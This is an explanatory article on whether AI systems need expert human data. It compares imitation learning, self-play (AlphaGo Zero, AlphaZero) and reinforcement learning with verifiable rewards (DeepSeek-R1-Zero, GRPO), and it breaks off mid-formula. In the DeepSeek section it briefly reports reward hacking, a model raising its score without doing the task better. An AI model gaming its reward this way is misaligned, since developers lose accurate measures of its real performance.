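# Self-play, verifiable rewards and the need for expert human data

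## What expert data is and what might replace it

Expert data is material that skilled people produce and a system learns from, such as games, worked solutions, case notes and grades. All of today's language models learned at least partly from it. Whether a machine can surpass the best human practitioners without learning from them is an old question in artificial intelligence. In 2017 the company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. But board games are unusual because their rules are short and the final position settles who won. It is much less obvious that the same approach could produce a system that does a tax lawyer's work, and researchers disagree about how much of professional work resembles chess.

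### Copying, and trial and error

One way to build a chess program is to collect many master games and train the program to predict the move the master made in each position. This is imitation learning. Each game is an expert trace, a record of how a skilled person did a task. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. This training uses only the moves masters played, with no information about whether those moves were good.

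Reinforcement learning needs no recorded moves. The program plays, and at the end it receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training makes choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the program plays again. It needs an opponent, and a copy of itself is the easiest one of the right strength to provide. Self-play is training in which a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them.

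Imitating a tax lawyer would mean collecting memos, returns and opinion letters and training a model to predict the next word in them. Developers of language models already train on such documents, along with much of the internet. A language model trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. It is also an imitation learner, but its traces come from all kinds of writers, only some of whom are experts.

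Reinforcement learning for such a model treats the client's question as the situation, $x$, and the whole answer as the action, $y$. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of models trained this way, writes the quantity to maximize as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{D}$ for the pool of questions, $p_\theta$ for the policy and $r$ for the reward. In practice the model samples an answer, and training shifts $\theta$ so as to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. (Developers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on that question, so that below-average answers become less likely.) No model answer appears anywhere in the formula. All the difficulty has moved into $r$.

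Tax advice has no win or loss to supply the reward $r$. For some of the work, the reward can come from a verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an output is right without asking a person each time, such as an answer checker, a fixed rule or a software test. A program can check the tax due on a return by recomputing it, but it can't tell whether a family was wise to move its business into a trust. For questions like that, developers usually ask lawyers to mark the better of two answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their marks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a verifier supplies the reward instead, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

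### Four kinds of dependence

The phrase "expert data" covers several things that experts supply, and a system can need some of them and not others.

| What experts supply | Chess | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Traces: records of their work | master games | memos, filed returns, opinion letters |
| Tasks: problems and practice environments | composed puzzles | invented client files, exam questions |
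| Judgments: grades, preferences, rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) | a grandmaster's opinion that White stands better | a partner's corrections to a junior's draft |
| Checks: rules, proof checkers, instruments, datasets | the rules of the game | a tax calculator, an answer key |

AlphaZero dropped traces and judgments but kept the check. It had no evaluation formula tuned by grandmasters, and it needed no tasks beyond the starting position. Silver and colleagues list everything the program had from the start, and the main item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game was over and to score the result. The other items are minor: the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a cap on game length. Because the rules determine the winner instantly and without error, the program could check the result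 of every game it played, however many it played.

The same substitution happened in Go, in two steps. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn how to play, first from databases of games (AlphaGo) and later from self-play (AlphaGo Zero). Self-play replaced the game records, but AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules of Go.

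The human data that language models have dropped is mostly preferences, which RLVR replaces with checks that a program can run. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists reduced subjectivity and cost as the main advantage of RLVR. But the recipe in that survey begins with supervised training on demonstrations, so it still uses traces, and someone still has to write the problems and the answer key. When a developer reports that a system learned "without human data", they usually mean only that it learned without traces.

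Not every human verdict belongs in the "judgments" row. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes a verdict given before anything has happened from a report of what did happen. A pastry chef who reads a recipe and grades it is prejudging. Someone who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, which the paper counts as a "grounded" reward even though it comes from a person. For the tax lawyer, the partner's grade on a draft is a prejudgment, while the tax authority's decision to accept or contest the return is a consequence.

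### Why imitation tends to stop near its sources

Suppose several lawyers answer the same questions and a model learns from all their answers equally. If the model imitates them perfectly, it will answer each question as a randomly chosen lawyer would. Its average score will then be the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best lawyer's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for an idealized learner with unlimited data, as long as it samples answers in the proportions it learned.

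Imitation is less reliable on long tasks because an imitator learns what to do in the situations its experts got into, and its own mistakes take it into others. A chess program that misplaces a bishop may reach a position that no master would have allowed. It has little to copy there, so it is more likely to err again. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this cascade of errors as a central difference between imitation learning and ordinary supervised learning, where the examples a system meets in use resemble those it trained on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, explains that a robot can match its demonstrations closely and still fail at the whole task, because one slightly misaligned grasp leads to a view it has never seen.

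To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose a task has $H$ steps, the imitator slips with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each one, and a slip ruins every step after it. A slip at step $t$ then ruins about $H - t$ steps, so summing over all steps gives an expected loss of about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the expected loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid growth with $H^2$, even one that can query the expert as it learns.

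Still, this tendency has exceptions. Suppose three tax lawyers answer questions on three topics that come up equally often, and each lawyer is reliably wrong on a different topic and right on the other two. Each scores two thirds, and so does a model that samples among their answers. A model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%, because two of the three lawyers are right on every topic. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the sampling temperature, a standard setting that controls how strongly a language model favours its most probable output, has this effect. It amounts to taking a majority vote among the people in the training data.

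The vote helps only where the lawyers make different errors. If all three learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook, the model will repeat it more consistently than any of them. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the voting effect skill denoising and add two other routes. Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, a model can beat both this way only if

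$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that an example of $x$ in the training data came from $a$. In words, whoever writes more about a question has to be, on the whole, the one who answers it better. That is plausible for tax law. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out where it fails: a model that learns to sound like the people who write about a topic will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

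The remaining route, skill generalization, covers questions that no single expert could answer but that a model can answer by combining what two experts know. For example, a model could combine a cryptographer's knowledge with a lawyer's to answer whether an algorithm is legal. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a machine could surpass its teachers.

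A bolder argument is that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened, while a model predicting that section has to work out the results without seeing them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the same point with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years but never found the laws behind them. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better the more it understood planetary motion.

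This establishes that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, which answers the claim that the data imposes a hard cap, but it doesn't establish that any actual model gets there. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the best possible score on a training task is a poor guide to what a particular system will reach, and *If Anyone Builds It* itself treats whether present architectures and data are adequate as a separate question.

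### Doing and checking

Reinforcement learning gets around the imitator's problem only if something can recognize good work that the learner did not copy from anyone. Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. A beginner can confirm a checkmate in a few seconds, even though forcing one against a strong opponent is hard.

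Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this difference a generation-verification gap. They connect it to the widespread belief among computer scientists that P does not equal NP, which would mean that computers can check solutions to some problems quickly but can't always find them quickly. They are concerned with learning, though, and use a maze as an example. To learn to recognize a good route, a system needs examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall and, for contrast, any paths that don't. To learn to walk the maze, it needs to know which way to turn at every cell.

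Swamy and colleagues use the gap to explain why training a reward model on human preferences can help, even though the model can't contain any information that was missing from those preferences. They argue that a checker is simpler to learn than a policy, and that reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple checker. This explanation assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. They cite several lines of research in support of that assumption, but it does not follow from P and NP.

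People can also recognize much that they could not produce or explain, which Cunningham attributes to tacit knowledge. A client who could never draft a clear letter can usually tell which of two letters is clearer. Expert judgments can therefore improve a model beyond the level of expert traces, though perhaps not indefinitely, since Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on people's ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

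Checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, gives several examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Testing a diet of bison and broccoli would take years, though anyone can propose it in a second. The essay also explains how people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests in advance. This still takes expert work, but the expert builds the check once instead of grading each answer.

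The same essay proposes five properties that each make a task easier to train for: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. The arithmetic on a tax return has nearly all of these properties. Advice on restructuring a business largely lacks the first two, because competent lawyers disagree about it and an audit might come years later or never. Some tasks can only be checked against people. Cunningham's example is what a sentence means, where the standard is how an ordinary reader understands it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training without reference answers, finds the same difficulty in more everyday tasks, since many requests to follow an instruction have no single exact test of success.

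Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Silver and Sutton expect systems to learn mostly from their own experience, with human data playing a minor role. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg, as Physics World reported, that the deepest question for AI is "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". A second group thinks human text is essential for training the base model, but that training can then continue with verifiable rewards and no new expert traces. A third group thinks most professional work, including the tax lawyer's, has no adequate verifier, so experts must keep defining what counts as good.

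## The case for learning without any human data

Silver and Sutton's confidence in learning from experience comes largely from results in Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The network that chose its moves first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning. The following year DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random moves, and after three days of training it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

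"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" concluded that a program can surpass people even in the hardest domains when it starts with only the basic rules. It also argued for learning without expert data because such data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and even good data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network that takes in the current board and the last few positions. It produces a probability for each possible move, written $p$, and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. At the start of training the network's weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

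The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves on an internal copy of the board. Each run starts from the current position $s$ and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that the search has found after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search relies mainly on $P$ in early runs and more on $Q$ in later ones.

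When a run reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the averages of all the moves that led there. After 1,600 runs, which together take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the number of visits to each move into new probabilities, $\pi$. These are usually much better than $p$, because the search can reveal that a natural-looking move loses a group of stones five moves later.

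The program plays whole games against itself in this way. At the end the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every position in the game with $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player wins, the penalty is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the player loses, it is $1.2^2 = 1.44$.

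The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$ penalizes the network for move probabilities that differ from the search's. Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The penalty is then about 1.19. If the network had matched the search exactly, the penalty would be about 0.64, the lowest possible value for these search probabilities.

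The last term is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a small constant, $c$. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

After enough of this training, the network's first guess resembles what previously took 1,600 runs to find. The next search starts from that better guess and finds still better moves, which become the next training targets. As a safeguard, a new network took over producing the training games only if it beat the best network so far in more than 55% of 400 test games.

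A system that learns from its own search could confirm its own mistakes. AlphaGo Zero has some protection because the rules determine the game result $z$, so if the network wrongly rates a type of position as winning, its training data will include losses from such positions. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates as bad.

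### What human games added

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the same two-hour time limits as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialized AI chips, while its opponent ran on 48.

That score is weaker evidence about human data than it looks, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues tested the redesign by training the old and new designs on the same self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

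For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. They tested both networks on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |
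| Playing strength | better at first | better within 24 hours |

(The paper's main text says that the human-trained network predicted the winners better, but its own table of errors shows the opposite.)

The network trained on human games predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player. This matters for any field where developers measure progress by how closely a system matches experts. Some of AlphaGo Zero's disagreements with the professionals were presumably mistakes, but on the whole its choices won more games. It was also better at predicting who would win a professional game, even though it had never trained on one. That second result deserves some caution, because the researchers gave winner prediction very little weight when they trained the human-data network, to stop it from memorizing results. A network trained on professional games might also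 have done better than one trained on amateur games.

This experiment compares pure imitation with pure self-play, but developers more often want to know whether to start with human data and then continue with reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master that way. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed board features. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, later beat Master 89–11.

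The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had an Elo rating of 3,739, Master had 4,858 and the larger AlphaGo Zero had 5,185. So Master, which started from human games, had already made more than three quarters of the improvement. The remaining 327 points may come from dropping those games, from dropping the hand-designed features or from differences in training, and the paper doesn't separate these. It does show that human games were unnecessary in Go, and that a program without them could end up stronger. But Master was also far beyond human level, so starting from human games hadn't limited it to that level.

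AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from human players. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. But it was late to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which are among the first things human beginners learn.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi with few changes. Chess can end in a draw, so the network predicted an expected score instead of the probability of winning. Rotating or reflecting the board changes the game in chess and shogi, so unlike the Go program, AlphaZero did not train on rotated and reflected positions. In the 100-game matches reported in its 2017 paper, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the leading chess program, Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. Chess players objected to Stockfish's settings, but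 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published the next year, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

### From built-in knowledge to human data

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, sees Go as one instance of a pattern in the history of AI. He argues that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method overtakes these programs by using much more computation. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton thinks this happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper,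 while hand-built knowledge tends to make a program too complicated to benefit from it. He concludes that researchers should build agents that can make discoveries themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

The essay's examples are stronger evidence against hand-written rules than against human data. The speech systems that eventually won learned from huge sets of recordings of people. Language models are an awkward case for the same reason, since they contain few hand-written rules about language but learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They showed how far a general method can go with more computation, but Sutton expects the finite supply of text to hold them back.

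Silver and Sutton explicitly extend the case against hand-written rules to human data. They argue that most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be. They also say that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurements. Fast progress by other means, such as reinforcement learning, wouldn't contradict this claim. Their deeper argument is that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from the record of what people already know, which would be true even if text were unlimited.

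"Welcome to the Era of Experience" presents a thought experiment about a system trained to reason like the people of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and three hundred years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. A system that only imitates the reasoning of its time could not do this, and would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

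This argument applies to imitation without any contact with the world. Human knowledge could still be a good starting point, since the people who replaced Newton's mechanics had first learned it.

Silver and Sutton propose that systems learn from long streams of experience. Today's assistants mostly work in short episodes, answering a question and carrying little or nothing over to the next episode. The health assistant they imagine would track a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and learn which of its suggestions had helped. It could recommend something that had no immediate benefit, or even made things worse in the short term, if it helped later. It would also learn a model of the world and use it to plan, for example by predicting how joining a gym would change a user's heart rate.

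The rewards would come from measurements like heart rate, exam results, profits or the strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to choose and combine these measurements according to what the user asks for. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to correct the reward. In this scheme "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". So the paper that gave this position its name still needs people to say what they want and whether they got it.

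### A world larger than any simulator

If human data runs short, developers could generate synthetic data with computer programs, or let agents practise in simulated worlds. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on such synthetic data is "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who joined the interview, said one reason is that someone must decide which synthetic data is good. To teach a drone to fly by echolocation, like a bat, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to produce the right examples, so human expertise would still be the bottleneck.

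Sutton's own reason is more basic: "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic." A simulator may leave out the wear in a robot's motors, or what the person across the table is thinking. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, and they call this the big world hypothesis. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. Any agent must therefore work with approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

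One interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation and then adapt them to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from real driving and fix them, probably several times. Javed thinks agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves", which they could correct from experience.

The reply includes the concession that simulation can work where a team of engineers is willing to maintain it. That concession is substantial because driving is a large and messy activity. The cost argument also depends on how much engineering a field is worth. A company might pay for a detailed simulator of city traffic but not for one of a small town's planning office.

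Sutton and Javed are also less opposed to human data than their reputation suggests. Javed said developers can do as much pre-training as they like, and that the real disagreement is over models that stop learning once people start using them. Sutton said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. They argue that learning must continue after training, which is compatible with pre-training a system on the whole internet.

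Continuing to learn is technically hard, however. When a network updates its weights after each new example, it tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks the solution is to give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new random units to the network. Sutton and colleagues have published an algorithm, continual backprop, that adds these units. Sutton hopes that combining the two methods will produce much better continual learning within a couple of years, so this is still a research programme.

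### The companies betting on it

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls it the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired three researchers who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

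The clearest statement of Ineffable Intelligence's plan comes from two of its investors, Huang and Lin. Their *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that acquires all of its knowledge, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, through experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. This is the purest version of the case against human data, and it is much more radical than what Silver and Sutton wrote together.

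Huang and Lin use AlphaGo Zero to support the case for learning without human data. They say that removing human pre-training and learning purely through self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Their comparison leaves out AlphaGo Master, which had reached 4,858 with human games.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. The lab's name recalls OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design Sutton had already outlined in *The Oak Architecture*. An OaK agent would keep learning in all its parts. It would also set itself smaller problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and use those skills to plan in larger steps. Sutton wants its model of the world to predict things like whether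 a certain job would make someone happy, which a physics simulator can't do. But he told an audience in Shanghai that nobody can build OaK yet and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

Neither company appears to have published a technical result yet. Their funding and hires show that experienced people take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works outside games.

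The two companies also seem to disagree about where an agent should learn. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's system will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like one or more simulators. If Sutton is right that every simulator is tiny compared with the real world, a system trained in simulation may learn its simulator very well and still be unprepared for reality.

### What a game supplies

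The obvious objection is that Go has exact rules, unlimited practice and an undisputed winner, while most real-world problems have none of these. Silver and Sutton accept much of this, writing that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They think this move is now possible because agents can use computers, run code and observe the results. Their argument is more convincing for some of Go's three advantages than for others.

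Exact rules may be the easiest to do without. AlphaGo Zero used them to work out what each move would lead to, but a program can learn to predict this instead. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in 2019 for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Sutton therefore went too far when he told Sequoia Capital that there are no instances of a system doing this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovers for itself, which is easier to defend. MuZero still practised in the real games, with real scores.

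Unlimited practice is harder to replace. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A fitness assistant with a million users, waiting six months for each result, would need almost two and a half years to collect as many outcomes. Those outcomes would also be noisier, because a user's heart rate depends on much besides the assistant's advice. A tax lawyer has far fewer than a million clients. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs trials, which take time. They mention this delay as a possible safety benefit because it would slow AI self-improvement, but it would also slow learning in medicine.

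Even in Go, the clearest success for learning without human data, researchers had to change the scoring rules. Silver and colleagues explain that the rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, as a beginner program's games very often do. They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score. They could do this because good play is similar enough under both sets of rules. The equivalent is much less clear for advice on a family business, where the owners may care about tax, control and keeping the peace between siblings. Profit is easy to measure, but a system that maximized it could give them terrible advice.

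Self-play also gives a system something to learn from in its very first game. AlphaGo Zero began by playing Go at random, and one side still won each game. A system that produced random letters would practically never write a useful tax memo, so it would have no rewards to learn from. AlphaProof, the mathematics program that Silver and Sutton offer as an early success of learning from experience, was given around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs before it generated a hundred million of its own. A superlearner with no human data would need some other way to get started, perhaps a long series of easier tasks that someone would have to design.

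## The case for human text plus verifiable rewards

Human text gives a model a starting point for learning from verifiable rewards. A base model has trained on many pages of mathematics, so its first attempts at a competition question look like solutions, and a few of them reach the right answer, which a verifier can reward. On this view, developers still need general human text, but they can stop paying experts to write worked solutions.

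The best-known evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the keys to complex reasoning are "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computational resources", not large-scale human annotation.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

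DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore much written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those indirectly.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, hypothesizing that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. People often leave their checking and second thoughts out of written solutions, so a model that copies those solutions doesn't practice checking or reconsidering its work.

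DeepSeek instead gave the model a question and a short instruction to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. A program then added up two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, it compared the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics, and ran the submitted program on a set of tests in coding. For the format reward, it checked that the tags were in place. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. The team avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had seen such judges lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

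Training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number. The share of correct attempts on this test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each question, the score was 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants.

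The AIME questions were public before DeepSeek finished collecting its training text in July 2024. The team removed passages that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad from later in 2024, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The answers also grew much longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had supplied no examples of a model checking its work. Some of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer and scores jumped.

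R1-Zero shows that a model can become very good at competition mathematics without a stage of training on worked solutions. Guo and colleagues also claim that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance. Their results don't test this claim, because they didn't train a matching model on human solutions and then give it the same reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master is a reason to doubt the claim, since that program started from human games.

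R1-Zero also depended on people for its tasks and checks. DeepSeek's reasoning data included programming problems and about 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Each had an answer or a set of tests that a program could use to check the model's response. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Proof assistants can check proofs, but only those written in a formal language.

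Programs written by experts sometimes helped to train a model by improving the tests of its answers, without the model having to imitate them. DeepSeek, for example, collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an older model generate new tests. It then used contestants' correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and their incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed mistakes.

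### The training rule

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is hard when answers are long, because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the beginning. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this saves memory but usually takes many more answers per question.

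If the answers in a group receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other results for the same eight attempts give:

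| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The last column equals the group size times the standard deviation, so a question has the most influence when the model gets it right half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates GRPO and two later variants through this standard deviation.

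When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) The model learns nothing about the problem from such a group, though with a format reward it could still learn to place its tags correctly.

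This makes the base model very important. If it solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. At one in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, and nearly all the computation spent on that question is wasted. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the base model's training text with enabling it to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then select and improve. Researchers disagree about how much of the final ability the base model already had.

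The advantages enter a longer formula that limits how far each update can go. For a question $x$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, GRPO maximizes the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

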